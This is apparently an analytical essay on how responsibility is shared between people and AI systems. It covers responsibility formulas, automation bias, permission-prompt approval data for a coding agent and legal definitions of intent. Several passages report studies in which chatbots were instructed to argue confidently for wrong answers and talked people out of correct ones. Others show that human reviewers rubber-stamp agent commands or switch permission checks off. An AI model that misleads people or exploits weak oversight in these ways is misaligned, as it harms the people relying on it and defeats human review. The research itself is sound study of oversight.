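| Follows 97% of recommendations | 0.19 |
| Follows 80% of recommendations | 0.72 |
| Flips a coin | 1.00 |

The scale is far from proportional, since an officer who departs from one recommendation in five already gets almost three quarters of the credit.

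Douer and Meyer use the formula to work out what share a perfectly rational person would have. Their example is a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or not, with an operator who decides whether to fire. The operator's share depends mainly on how well they can tell targets from other objects compared with the machine. If the machine's ability is more than double the operator's, the operator's share falls below 20 per cent, and if it is more than triple, the share is close to zero. When their abilities are equal, the operator's share is 40 to 60 per cent if both are good, and 60 to 80 per cent if both are poor, because the operator has little reason to rely on a poor machine.

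The score is the same whether the weapon waits for the operator's approval or fires unless the operator stops it, because the operator has the same information and the same choices in both arrangements. Douer and Meyer conclude that a rule requiring a "human in the loop" guarantees very little, and that seems right if the machine is good enough.

### Agreement without influence

The officer who flips a coin gets the highest possible score without reading a single file, so a high share need not reflect any care. By contrast, an officer who reverses every recommendation scores zero, because the AI's output predicts her choice perfectly, even though the bank never does what the AI proposed.

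A third case, which like the other loan examples is not Douer and Meyer's own, is more damaging. Suppose the officer never sees the AI's recommendation. Half of the applicants deserve a loan, and she and the AI each judge 97 per cent of them correctly, with independent errors. They agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

0.97² + 0.03² ≈ 0.94

At that rate of agreement, her share under the formula is only about 0.32, even though the AI had no influence on her. If both of them were always right, her share would be zero.

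The officer and the AI can agree because one follows the other or because both are responding to the same applicant. The formula cannot distinguish these cases because it measures association, not influence or care. Douer and Meyer describe the score as the proportion of the output distribution that "does not result from automation", which is wrong in this case. They note that the score is related to Theil's uncertainty coefficient, a standard measure of association, but argue that theirs goes further because it covers a whole system with many interdependent variables. When the only variables are the officer's choice and the AI's recommendation, however, the score is exactly one minus Theil's coefficient.

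The limits they list are that the people and the machine must behave in a stable way over time, that the model leaves out how long decisions take, and that the weapon example assumes a rational operator who knows how accurate the machine is. They do not list agreement through a shared cause.

A defender could say that the score measures whether the person is replaceable. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) explains a score of zero as a case in which "the same outcomes would be achieved without human involvement". On this reading 0.32 is a sensible result, because a bank that dismissed the officer and used the AI would make the same decision about 94 per cent of the time. That could be useful for planning staff. But the bank could equally well switch off the AI and keep the officer, so the score does not show which of them decided.

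To find out whether the AI's recommendation influences the officer, someone has to change the recommendation, keep the file the same, and see whether the officer's answer changes. Experimenters do this when they deliberately give people wrong advice.

### Two experiments with rectangles

Douer and Meyer tested their predictions on students at Tel Aviv University, who played quality inspectors in a factory. Each item was a rectangle on a screen. Defective items tended to be longer than intact ones, but the lengths overlapped. A red or green square showed how an automatic system had classified the item, and the student then accepted or rejected it. Students earned a point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting an intact item, and lost two for accepting a defective one.

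In the first experiment, half of the 60 participants saw rectangles that were hard to tell apart, and half saw easier ones. Each participant judged 100 items with a system that was right 69 per cent of the time and 100 with one that was right 87 per cent of the time. The predicted share is the share a perfectly rational person would have.

| Participant | System | Predicted share | Measured share |
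|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Less accurate | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| Accurate | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| Accurate | Accurate | 47% | 60% |

The second experiment gave 30 new participants the hard rectangles and two accurate systems. One system gave the two kinds of error the same relative weight as the students' payoffs did. With this system, the predicted share was again 12 per cent and the measured share was 43 per cent. The other system was weighted so heavily towards catching defects that it flagged 99.6 per cent of them, along with 65 per cent of the intact items. Only about half of its red signals were correct. The predicted share was 73 per cent and the measured share was 85 per cent.

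Across the six conditions, predicted and measured shares had a correlation of 0.98. A correlation can be that high even when individual predictions are far off, and two of these missed by 30 points. Both misses were for weak judges with a strong system, who relied too much on their own judgment. In the first experiment, these students combined the two sources so badly that they were less accurate than the system alone. They would have been more accurate if they had just copied the coloured square, but their share would then have been zero.

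Shared causes affect these figures too. Based on the published error rates, an accurate participant who completely ignored the accurate system would still have scored only a little under 0.8, because both were usually right about the same items. Some of the gap between the measured 60 per cent and a full share is therefore not due to the system's influence.

Douer and Meyer also report a more direct measure of influence. They estimated how long a rectangle had to be before each student rejected it, once for items with a red square and once for items with a green one. Someone who ignores the system uses the same cutoff for both, however often their decisions match its advice. The cutoffs differed in all four conditions of the first experiment, so the squares affected people's judgement. The gap was widest, at 2.0 standard deviations, for the less accurate students using the accurate system,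 though a rational person in their position would have had a gap of 3.9. A bank could not easily copy this method, because it has no single number for what an officer sees in a file.

After using each system, the students rated their own contribution from 1 to 7 by answering three questions, such as whether they had relied on the system more than on their own abilities. The less accurate students rated their contribution at 4.3 with the poor system and 2.5 with the good one, and the accurate students rated theirs at 4.9 and 3.9. These ratings broadly followed the same pattern as the measured shares, and Douer and Meyer conclude that people judged their contribution "quite accurately". But the ratings can't show whether anyone with a 46 per cent share believed it was 46 per cent. In the second experiment, perceived and measured shares became identical after rescaling, but with only two conditions,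 rescaling makes a match almost automatic.

The students also seem to have judged their contribution indirectly, through their opinion of the system. In a statistical analysis, that opinion affected their ratings more than their measured share did. If that is right, a person told that a machine is excellent may feel that she contributed little even when she overruled it often.

Douer and Meyer also asked students whether a human aided by the system "remains responsible for the classification process". The less accurate students gave this 4.3 out of 7 for the accurate system, although they had rated their own contribution at 2.5. Douer and Meyer rescale the two sets of answers and treat them as the same judgement about different people. But the wording also differs, and "remains responsible" could easily mean that the job is still the human's. Students may have believed that the person did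 little but should still answer for the classification.

### Judging a single past decision

An average over hundreds of files doesn't help much when one decision has gone wrong. In 2011 the Swiss bank UBS lost more than $2 billion through one trader's unauthorised deals, and an inquiry found that the bank had failed to act on a warning from its own systems. The chief executive resigned. Douer and Meyer begin their 2023 paper with this case and ask whether people should always have to resign after ignoring a warning that turns out to be correct. They offer two measures for a single event.

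The first is the person's share of the information behind the decision. It compares three estimates of the chance that something is wrong: one from the machine's warning alone, one from what the person saw alone, and one that combines both correctly. The closer the combined estimate is to the person's own, the larger her share. If D is the distance between two estimates, the share is:

D(combined, machine) / [D(combined, machine) + D(combined, person)]

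The second measure is how reasonable the choice was, given the combined estimate and how bad each kind of mistake would be. The best available choice scores 1, and other choices score lower the further their expected value falls below that of the best choice.

Douer and Meyer's abstract worked example can be applied to a loan officer who overrides a machine's warning that a borrower will default. One borrower in five defaults, and the machine is somewhat better than the officer at identifying who will default. Based on the warning alone, the chance of default is about 72 per cent, but based on the officer's own very reassuring evidence alone, it is 1 per cent. Combining the two correctly gives 8 per cent. Her share of the information is 79 per cent, and approving the loan scores 1 for reasonableness. The borrower then defaults, as the machine warned. She was still right to approve the loan,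 and following the warning would have scored almost zero.

That treats her much more fairly than judging her by the result. But the first measure assumes that she combined the evidence perfectly. It would give the same 79 per cent to an officer who saw the same reassuring facts and ignored them, so it describes the evidence available to her more than what she did with it.

A technical weakness of the second measure is that it depends on the unit of money used. A choice worth $1,000 less than the best one scores 0.37 if the bank counts in thousands of dollars and practically zero if it counts in single dollars. Douer and Meyer acknowledge that the scores are nearly always close to 0 or 1. In practice, then, the measure mostly shows whether the officer made the best choice.

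### Who made the difference

A different approach is to ask whether the outcome would have changed if someone had acted otherwise. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn this into a score. Let N be the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on what this person did. The person's degree of responsibility is then:

1 / (N + 1)

If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, every supporter is pivotal, so N is 0 and each scores 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote was pivotal, so N is 5 and each voter scores 1/6. The scores don't have to add up to 1.

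The manager, the officer and the AI would each score 1 for the credit committee's decision to approve the loan, even though each of them would have declined it. The loan had to meet three requirements, and each passed by two votes to one, so changing any single "yes" to "no" would have blocked it.

Pivotality also reverses some of the entropy-based results. If the officer never sees the AI's recommendation, changing it would not affect the decision, so the AI scores 0, as it should. An officer who signs everything has an entropy share of zero, but if a refusal cannot go out without her signature, she scores 1, even if she was never likely to withhold it. The AI also scores 1, because she would have signed the opposite recommendation too.

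Douer and Meyer considered this score but did not use it, because it applies to one known set of actions, whereas a designer wants an average over all the cases a system will meet, most of which involve chance. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) also objects that the score counts only the smallest set of changes. Suppose a bank reverses a refusal only if the manager and at least one of two officers agree, and all three let it stand. Each of them scores 1/2, although a reversal needed the manager and only one of the officers. The paper argues instead for the Shapley value, which averages the difference each party makes over every order in which the parties could join in. That gives the manager 2/3 and each officer 1/6.

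Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions, and they treat knowledge separately. Their *degree of blame* is the responsibility a person could expect to bear, given what she knew or should have known before acting. In a firing squad of ten where only one rifle is loaded and nobody knows which, the shooter with the loaded rifle has a responsibility of 1 and the others have none, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

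The loan officer's blame depends heavily on what she should have known. If she reasonably believes that 3 per cent of the AI's refusals are mistaken, her degree of blame for turning away a qualified applicant is 0.03 each time she signs a refusal. If she should have noticed that the figure was 30 per cent for one group, her degree of blame is 0.3 for each refusal she signs in that group.

In *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013) found that people who divide responsibility informally consider both something like pivotality and how important each party seemed before anyone acted. An officer whose approval the bank advertises as a safeguard might therefore get more of the responsibility than one who quietly processes forms.

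### An officer who signs everything

None of these scores shows whether the officer who signs everything is acting as an agent when she signs. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a test by defining agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently.

Kenton and colleagues give the example of a mouse that can go left or right to look for cheese. The cheese is usually on the right, so the mouse goes right. If the experimenters start putting it on the left, the mouse learns to go left. A rock that happens to block a pipe fails their test for agency, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. A thermostat also fails, because it would keep switching the heater on in the cold even if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring,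 so they count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent.

Suppose the bank tells the officer that, because of a data fault, the model will reject good borrowers from one region all week. If she keeps signing, her policy doesn't depend on how her signature affects applicants, so she is not an agent with respect to their loans. She may still be an agent with respect to something else, such as her bonus, if she starts reading the files once the bank announces that wrongful refusals will reduce it.

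Kenton and colleagues analyse a similar arrangement in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards. A component called the critic estimates how much reward each action would bring, and another called the actor picks the action the critic rates highest. The actor responds to a change in the world only because the critic's estimates change. The researchers' method still identifies two agents because the components have different goals: the critic's is to estimate accurately, and the actor's is to choose actions the critic rates highly. An officer who only wants to match the model's recommendation resembles the actor.

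The bank's model may not be much of a critic, though. A model whose settings are fixed after training doesn't adapt when the effects of its recommendations change, and Kenton and colleagues would generally count the training process as the agent, not the finished model. If the officer signs everything and the model is fixed, any adaptation to what happens to borrowers has to come from the vendor that retrains the model or the managers who can replace it. The test then points to the organisations behind the officer and the model rather than to either of them.

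This result calls for caution because, as Kenton and colleagues warn, what counts as a decision depends on which variables the analyst includes. Their method is also known to mistakenly merge a human and a robot into one agent when the two share a goal. It would therefore treat a loan officer and an AI as a single agent only because both wanted nothing but sound loans.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) goes further and objects that the same situation can pass or fail depending on how it is drawn. The method needs variables for the rules by which things happen, such as how often the cheese is on the right, as well as for what happens on a given day. The theory doesn't specify when to add the variables for the rules, and in one example the method finds an agent when they are included but not in an essentially identical version without them. The paper also calls the method theoretical and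 says people can't apply it in practice. That criticism applies less to a human officer, since a bank can tell her that the model has changed and watch what she does.

Douer and Meyer's second experiment offers a similar comparison, because every student used both systems. They deferred a good deal to the well-matched system, and much less to the one whose red squares often meant throwing away intact items. The order in which they used the systems made no significant difference to their measured share. How far they deferred therefore depended on what following the system would lead to. An officer who follows 97 per cent of a model's recommendations because they have been accurate, and would stop if they got worse, has the same entropy share as one who follows just as many but would continue however bad they got, but only the first is an agent with respect to the loans.

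The students saw "correct" or "incorrect" after every item. A loan officer gets no such feedback about the people she turns down, because applicants who don't receive a loan have no chance to repay it. She might change her policy at once if someone told her that the model was misclassifying good borrowers, but without that information she might still sign every refusal.

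## Automation bias and rubber-stamping: what people do with AI suggestions

A loan officer who signs a wrongful refusal may have read the file, weighed the AI's reasons and been persuaded of something she would not have concluded on her own. Or she may have clicked "approve" without opening the file, which is *rubber-stamping*, approving a proposal without examining it. She made a judgement about the applicant, however poor, only in the first case.

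People may accept an AI's mistaken suggestion because bad reasons persuade them or because they have stopped looking at the reasons. Psychologists often discuss both failures as *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny and so adopt its errors. People persuaded by bad reasons need help telling them from good ones, but that won't help people who have stopped looking, since they won't notice better reasons however clearly they are displayed.

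### Pilots and false alarms

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation research in the 1990s. *Automation Bias*, a study of pilots in computerised cockpits by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, used the term for mistakes people make when they rely on a machine's cues instead of looking for information themselves. People make omission errors when they miss a problem that the machine didn't flag, and commission errors when they follow a wrong instruction from the machine without checking it or despite contrary evidence.

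Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students. They steered a symbol with a joystick while watching a map and some gauges, and had to press the right button at each of 100 events. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to press. These students knew that the aid was sometimes wrong and that the map and gauges never were. The aid failed to announce six events, and the students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of them, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other events the aid gave a wrong instruction, and the students obeyed it 3.92 times on average.

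Even so, the aid did more good than harm. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 events out of 100, and those without it to 83.7. The aid announced 94 per cent of events, but when Skitka asked the students who had used it to estimate the figure, their average answer was 81 per cent. Since they underestimated the aid, exaggerated faith in machines can't fully explain why they relied on it too much.

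Skitka considered two possible causes of commission errors. People might act on the machine's instruction before checking anything else, or they might see that the gauges contradict it and follow it anyway. This is close to the difference between the officer who never opens the file and the one who reads it and changes her mind.

Experienced people made commission errors too. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights in which the cockpit display falsely reported an engine fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down an engine, even though they had been told beforehand that five other indicators would show a real fire. The article suggests that self-doubt may have contributed, since a pilot who has not been following events closely may assume that he has missed something, not that the computer is wrong. A loan officer with a long queue of files could easily make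 the same assumption when a model has processed more of the applicant's information than she has.

### When the machine gives reasons

Unlike a fire alarm, a chatbot explains its verdict. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments, with 1,372 participants, on how people use a chatbot that is sometimes wrong. Everyone answered seven questions of a type that invites a quick mistake. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. Ten cents comes to mind first, but the correct answer is five cents.

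Participants with access to the chatbot, GPT-4o, could choose whether to open it for each question. Instructions hidden from them made it give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short, confident explanation each time. Participants opened it on roughly half of the questions. The table shows the share of its answers they followed.

| Experiment and condition | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed |
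|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 93% | 80% |
| Second, no time limit | 80% | 75% |
| Second, 30 seconds per question | 67% | 72% |
| Third, no reward or feedback | 88% | 80% |
| Third, reward and feedback | 92% | 58% |

Except in the last row, people were rather poor at telling good advice from bad, and their results followed the chatbot's. In the first experiment, people with no chatbot answered 45.8 per cent of questions correctly. With a chatbot available, the figure was 71.0 per cent when the chatbot was right and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong.

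The 80 per cent in the first row makes the chatbot look more influential than it was. People without it got more than half of the questions wrong, and its wrong answers were the ones that come to mind first, so many people who "followed" it would have written the same thing anyway. As with the loan officer's entropy score, agreement with the AI doesn't show that it influenced the person. The drop in accuracy is a better measure. Accuracy fell by 14 points across all questions where a wrong answer was available, but people opened the chatbot on only 53 per cent of those. If it made no difference on the rest, accuracy fell by about 27 points where they did open it, so about one in four of those answers still went from right to wrong. By the same calculation, right answers from the chatbot raised accuracy by about 46 points.

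In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a chance in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and were told immediately whether they had got it right. They rejected 42 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20 per cent among the other participants, and followed slightly more of its right ones. So they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. But the reward and feedback also made people much better on their own. On a question without the chatbot, they scored 64 per cent and the others 42 per cent. When the chatbot offered a wrong answer, the scores were 46 and 31 per cent. Wrong advice therefore lowered the motivated group's scores more, by about 19 points compared with 12, because they would have got more answers right without it. The same participants received both the money and the feedback, so the experiment can't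 separate the two effects.

The chatbot also made people more confident. In the first experiment, people with access to it rated their confidence at 77 per cent on average, compared with 65 per cent for those without, even though about half of its answers were wrong. People who received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. People who said they trusted AI followed wrong answers more often, and people who did better on a short intelligence test followed them less often.

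Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender" and say that the user stops deliberating altogether. Their experiments show which answers people gave, not how much they thought first. Someone who accepts a wrong answer after working through a plausible explanation of it leaves the same record as someone who copies it without thinking.

### People who argued and still gave in

People's reasoning is easier to see in conversations. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each. In one experiment with 420 students, the last question discussed was one the student had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95 per cent. The AI always argued for the wrong answer.

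It talked 42 per cent of these students out of the right answer. Among other students, who saw only a one-line message stating the wrong answer, 17 per cent gave in. The difference suggests that the argument accounted for much of the effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, had raised such persuasion by fluent chatbots as a plausible concern, but the studies it identified had not tested it directly.

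Across four experiments, about half of the participants asked the AI adviser probing questions, and 31 per cent openly disagreed with it. Flattery early in a conversation was associated with a higher chance of persuading the person, but it was not randomly assigned, so it may not have caused the change. The AI abandoned a false position in 11 per cent of the conversations in which the person initially disagreed with it. All of these conversations were with GPT-4.5. GPT-5, which replaced it in the last experiment, did not back down in any of 702 conversations, but that experiment also dropped the questions on which GPT-4.5 had most often backed down.

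The researchers had told both models to win the argument, and an assistant without that instruction would presumably give way more readily when it was wrong. But the students' example shows that someone can question an AI, think about its replies and still adopt its mistake. A bank that asked its officers to discuss each refusal with the model before signing would not necessarily protect the applicants.

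### Doctors and planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside the usual references. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases. About 70 per cent of each group consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician.

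Doctors who saw unaltered AI recommendations scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 per cent for those whose recommendations included planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points for reasoning and 18 points for how often the doctor's top diagnosis was correct. Both adjusted gaps are averages over all six cases, only three of which had planted errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered reasoning scores by about 28 points in the cases where they appeared. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show that these doctors would have done better alone.

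Experience seems to help, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale. They believed that the suggestions beside the images came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, which established the system's credibility, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly fell as follows:

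| Experience | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The groups did almost equally well when the suggestion was right, so a hospital that tested its radiologists only on such cases would hardly notice the value of experience. The experiment used an invented system, and radiologists might fairly soon stop trusting a real product that was wrong on 12 cases out of 40. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how easily a suggestion can displace a radiologist's judgement than of how often that happens in a clinic.

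These experiments mostly count how often people accept wrong advice, but rejecting good advice is a mistake too. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls these mistakes over-reliance and under-reliance, and uses "appropriate reliance" only for people who can tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with an AI that was right three times out of four, people overrode good advice in 20.8 per cent of trials and bad advice in 9.7 per cent, so an override was about twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one.

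That sounds as if people were worse than useless as a check, but there was three times as much good advice to override. Relative to how often each came up, people overrode about 28 per cent of the good advice and 39 per cent of the bad. They could tell the difference, just not very well. Changing the interface did little for this ability:

| | Good advice followed | Bad advice followed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
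| One interface | 67.8% | 56.2% | 11.6 points |
| Another interface | 77.4% | 64.6% | 12.8 points |

People using the second interface were more willing to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong. If a bank redesigned its screens and officers then overrode the model more often, the bank could not conclude that they were reviewing the model's recommendations any better.

Asking people to think harder has a mixed record. Cognitive forcing makes clinicians stop and consider other diagnoses. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that it did not reduce diagnostic error in a 2014 trial of medical students. However, that trial predates chatbots, and the reward and feedback in Shaw and Nave's third experiment made people more selective.

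People are not always easy to mislead. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams that answered questions with the help of AI systems. Bad advice led teams to abandon a right answer in only 1.7 per cent of the cases where they had started with one, and they missed 3.9 per cent of their opportunities to benefit from good advice. But when two AIs agreed on a wrong answer, teams abandoned a correct one more than 10 per cent of the time. They also judged explanations partly by surface features such as quotations, although coherent reasoning and a grasp of the question were what predicted that the AI was right. A second model at the bank might therefore make officers more confident in a mistake that both models make.

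### Wrong advice from people

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong advice from people misleads too, and that the right response to AI is calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how often the adviser is right. This is a fair objection to the studies of doctors. Qazi and colleagues compared bad AI advice with good AI advice, and Dratsch and colleagues did much the same, but neither experiment included a human adviser who made the same mistakes. A junior doctor might defer just as readily to a consultant, in which case the term "automation bias" would wrongly suggest that the habit is specific to automation.

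To test whether people treat advice differently because they think it comes from an AI, an experimenter would have to separate who wrote the advice from who the reader thinks wrote it. Doctors or loan officers would receive wrong advice written by an AI or a qualified colleague, randomly labelled "AI" or "colleague". Both advisers would need the same record of accuracy, and another group would work without advice to show how many mistakes people make by themselves. People would have a bias about machines if only the label affected their decisions, whereas an effect of the author alone would mean that the AI was simply a more or less convincing adviser than the colleague.

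In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) showed 46 people recruited online a series of X-rays, each with a verdict of "fractured" or "not fractured" labelled as coming from an AI or from other participants. About two thirds of the verdicts were right. People agreed with 82 per cent of the right ones and 26 per cent of the wrong ones, and the label made no detectable difference to how often they agreed. They took 90 milliseconds longer to respond to verdicts labelled as the AI's, which the researchers interpret as caution. The main findings held in a second experiment, in which the human advice supposedly came from expert radiologists.

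People can rate advice lower when they know an AI wrote it. In *Me vs. the machine?*, participants read advice written by ChatGPT. Those who believed another online worker had written it rated it as more effective and authentic than those who knew its source, and were more inclined to recommend following it. Participants only judged the advice and didn't act on it, so the experiment can't show which belief about its source would have misled more people.

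Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, then, appear to be right about the label, but who actually wrote the advice is a separate question. Jones and colleagues' last experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers recruited from the same pool as the people receiving the advice. The software called both "an advisor". At the end, each adviser argued against the participant's answer, sometimes for a true claim and sometimes for a false one.

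| Adviser | Won agreement to a true claim | Won agreement to a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 63% |

Human advisers in this study misled people about a third of the time, and the AI did so nearly twice as often. The humans were also much more convincing when they argued for the truth, while the AI's advantage from doing so was smaller and statistically marginal. People may therefore not be able to rely on an AI's false arguments being noticeably less convincing than its true ones.

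The human advisers, though, were strangers with no special knowledge who often had to argue against their own answers, and their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. A senior colleague at the bank would surely do better. Although GPT-5 was given a neutral name, 94 per cent of the people who talked to it recognised it as an AI. The experiment shows that a capable AI can mislead people more than an ordinary stranger can, but it does not show how the AI compares with an expert they know.

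To calibrate their trust in an AI, people need some way to learn how reliable it is. Jones and colleagues' experiment with confident students also varied the AI's record over the first four questions and whether the students learned the correct answers afterwards. With that feedback, an AI that had been right every time persuaded 67 per cent of the students on the final question, while one that had been wrong every time persuaded 21 per cent. Without feedback, the figures were 38 per cent for the AI that had been right and 48 per cent for the one that had been wrong, a difference that was not statistically significant.

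Feedback worked mostly by lowering initially high trust. The loan officer gets no feedback about the people she turns down, so telling her to trust the model only as much as is warranted would achieve little. The bank could give her old files on borrowers whose later record is known, have the model assess them afresh, and tell her after each answer how the borrower did. She would then see some of the model's mistaken refusals.

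### Approving without looking

In all of these experiments, participants were focused on the suggestion. In ordinary work, it may be one of dozens that day, and it often interrupts something else. The coding agent Claude Code normally asks its user's permission before it runs a command that could change or damage something. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of these prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval.

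Anthropic concludes that many users approve commands by reflex. The company released the figures in August 2026, when it announced that most users would no longer see these prompts by default, so it had an interest in showing that people review them badly. And the approval rate alone doesn't establish that they do. Let p be the share of proposals that are unsound, c the share of unsound proposals that a reviewer stops, and f the share of sound ones that she refuses by mistake. The share of all proposals that she refuses is then:

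r = pc + (1 − p)f

Suppose that 30 of every 1,000 commands are dangerous. A reviewer who reads everything and makes no mistakes refuses those 30. A reviewer who refuses 30 commands at random stops about one of the dangerous ones, but both reviewers have the same approval rate of 97 per cent.

A high approval rate limits how many bad proposals a reviewer can be catching, because nobody can stop more than they refuse. Suppose the loan officer overrides 3 per cent of the model's refusals, and an audit later finds that 10 per cent of the refusals were mistaken. Even if every override was justified, at least seven in ten of the mistaken refusals went out under her name. The bank can't know this without the audit, because an excellent officer could also override only 3 per cent if nearly all the model's refusals were sound.

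The difference between commands and plans is also ambiguous. The 39 per cent shows that people will send work back when they care about the result, so they don't agree to whatever the AI proposes. But plans may well need more correction than commands, because a competent plan can still differ from what the user wanted, while a command to list the files in a folder leaves little to dispute. Users in Anthropic's earlier study made most of the planning decisions and left most of the execution to the AI, and their rejections follow the same division.

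### A planted command

Anthropic got around the problem by planting a command that everyone should have refused. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no damage. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it.

Refusing 3 per cent of prompts at random would have stopped about 32 of the 1,053 commands. The testers stopped more than that, so at least some of them were reading the prompts. They refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, which is not far above the rate at which ordinary users refuse prompts of any kind.

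That decline is the best reason to think that most of these testers had stopped looking rather than been persuaded. A dangerous command doesn't become more convincing after fifty harmless ones, but a person's attention can easily fade. Some of the decline may have another cause, since people who click through prompts quickly are more likely to reach the fiftieth. The vendor recorded only whether each tester approved the command, so a few may have read it carefully and misunderstood it.

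The setting could have biased the result in either direction. The testers had no codebase of their own at risk and may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do much harm. A programmer with a live customer database might look more closely. But the testers also knew somebody was evaluating them, though not on what, and most people at work don't have that incentive to stay alert. The exact percentage probably won't carry over to other workplaces, least of all to a bank where each decision takes several minutes. The pattern of long runs of sound proposals with a rare bad one could carry over quite well, because a good model produces that pattern.

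Improving the model could therefore make the reviewer worse at catching its mistakes. If the bank's model makes fewer mistakes, the officer sees fewer reasons to override it, and each sound recommendation gives her a little more reason to skip the next file. Her approval rate rises, as it should, but the bank can't tell from that rate whether she would still notice an applicant the model had badly misjudged. To find out, it would have to do as Anthropic did and occasionally slip in a recommendation it knows is wrong, while making sure that no real applicant receives the result.

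Many programmers have changed their settings so that they see fewer permission prompts, or none. As of June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that lets some commands run without asking, and many of these rules are broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off entirely. Writing a rule is in one respect more deliberate than clicking "yes" fifty times, though it can look more careless, because the programmer decides while paying attention which actions the AI may take alone. A programmer who clicks through fifty prompts may have made no judgement about the last thirty, even though each is recorded as a separate approval.

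## Intent: whose purpose the decision carries out

We can't tell what someone intended from how much they contributed to a decision or how closely they reviewed it. A programmer who approves fifty commands without reading them still has a purpose, usually to finish the job. The loan officer who signs a wrongful refusal also has one, which may have little to do with the applicant.

### Aiming at a result, foreseeing it and risking it

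Criminal law has the most developed vocabulary for intent because many crimes depend on the offender's state of mind. In *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, Ashton (2021) arranges these states in a hierarchy and asks how they could apply to software.

The highest level of intent is direct intent, where someone acts in order to bring about a result. The result need not be likely. An assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss still intends to kill. People also intend whatever they must bring about to reach their goal. In 1960 an English court held that a man who had bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption had nonetheless intended to corrupt a public official.

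Oblique intent covers results that a person doesn't aim at but knows are virtually certain. Someone who puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance may not want to kill the passengers, but knows they will die if the bomb explodes. Recklessness means consciously taking an unreasonable risk. Negligence is a still lower level of fault, and roughly means failing to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed.

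Four officers at the bank could sign the same refusal, each in a different one of these states of mind. The first wants to keep a particular group out. The second only wants fewer defaults, but knows the model will turn away qualified members of that group. The third has heard complaints about the model and keeps signing anyway. The fourth has never thought about the problem, though a careful officer would have.

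### A test for intent

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give a formal definition of intent that could apply to a person or a machine. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would become just as good for the agent if it were guaranteed to cause that outcome too.

In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If he would get the money either way, leaving the garage alone would be just as good, so he intends to get the money. But if the car would be destroyed either way, that would give him no reason to spare the garage, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

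The definition needs two refinements. First, people often have several reasons for a decision, none of which is enough alone. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good and to get a tax deduction, but would keep her money if giving achieved only one of these. Ward and colleagues therefore look for a smallest set of outcomes that, if all were guaranteed, would make the alternative just as good. Alice intends everything in that set, but not the charity's newsletter, which she also receives. Second, they tie intent to particular circumstances, so that an agent doesn't intend an outcome that would have happened whatever it did.

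In symbols, let π be what the agent does, π′ an alternative and U the agent's utility, or how good things turn out by its own standards. Y is a set of outcomes and W the circumstances in which they are guaranteed. The agent intends the outcomes in Y when Y and W are as small as possible and:

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y fixed in W as π would have left it]

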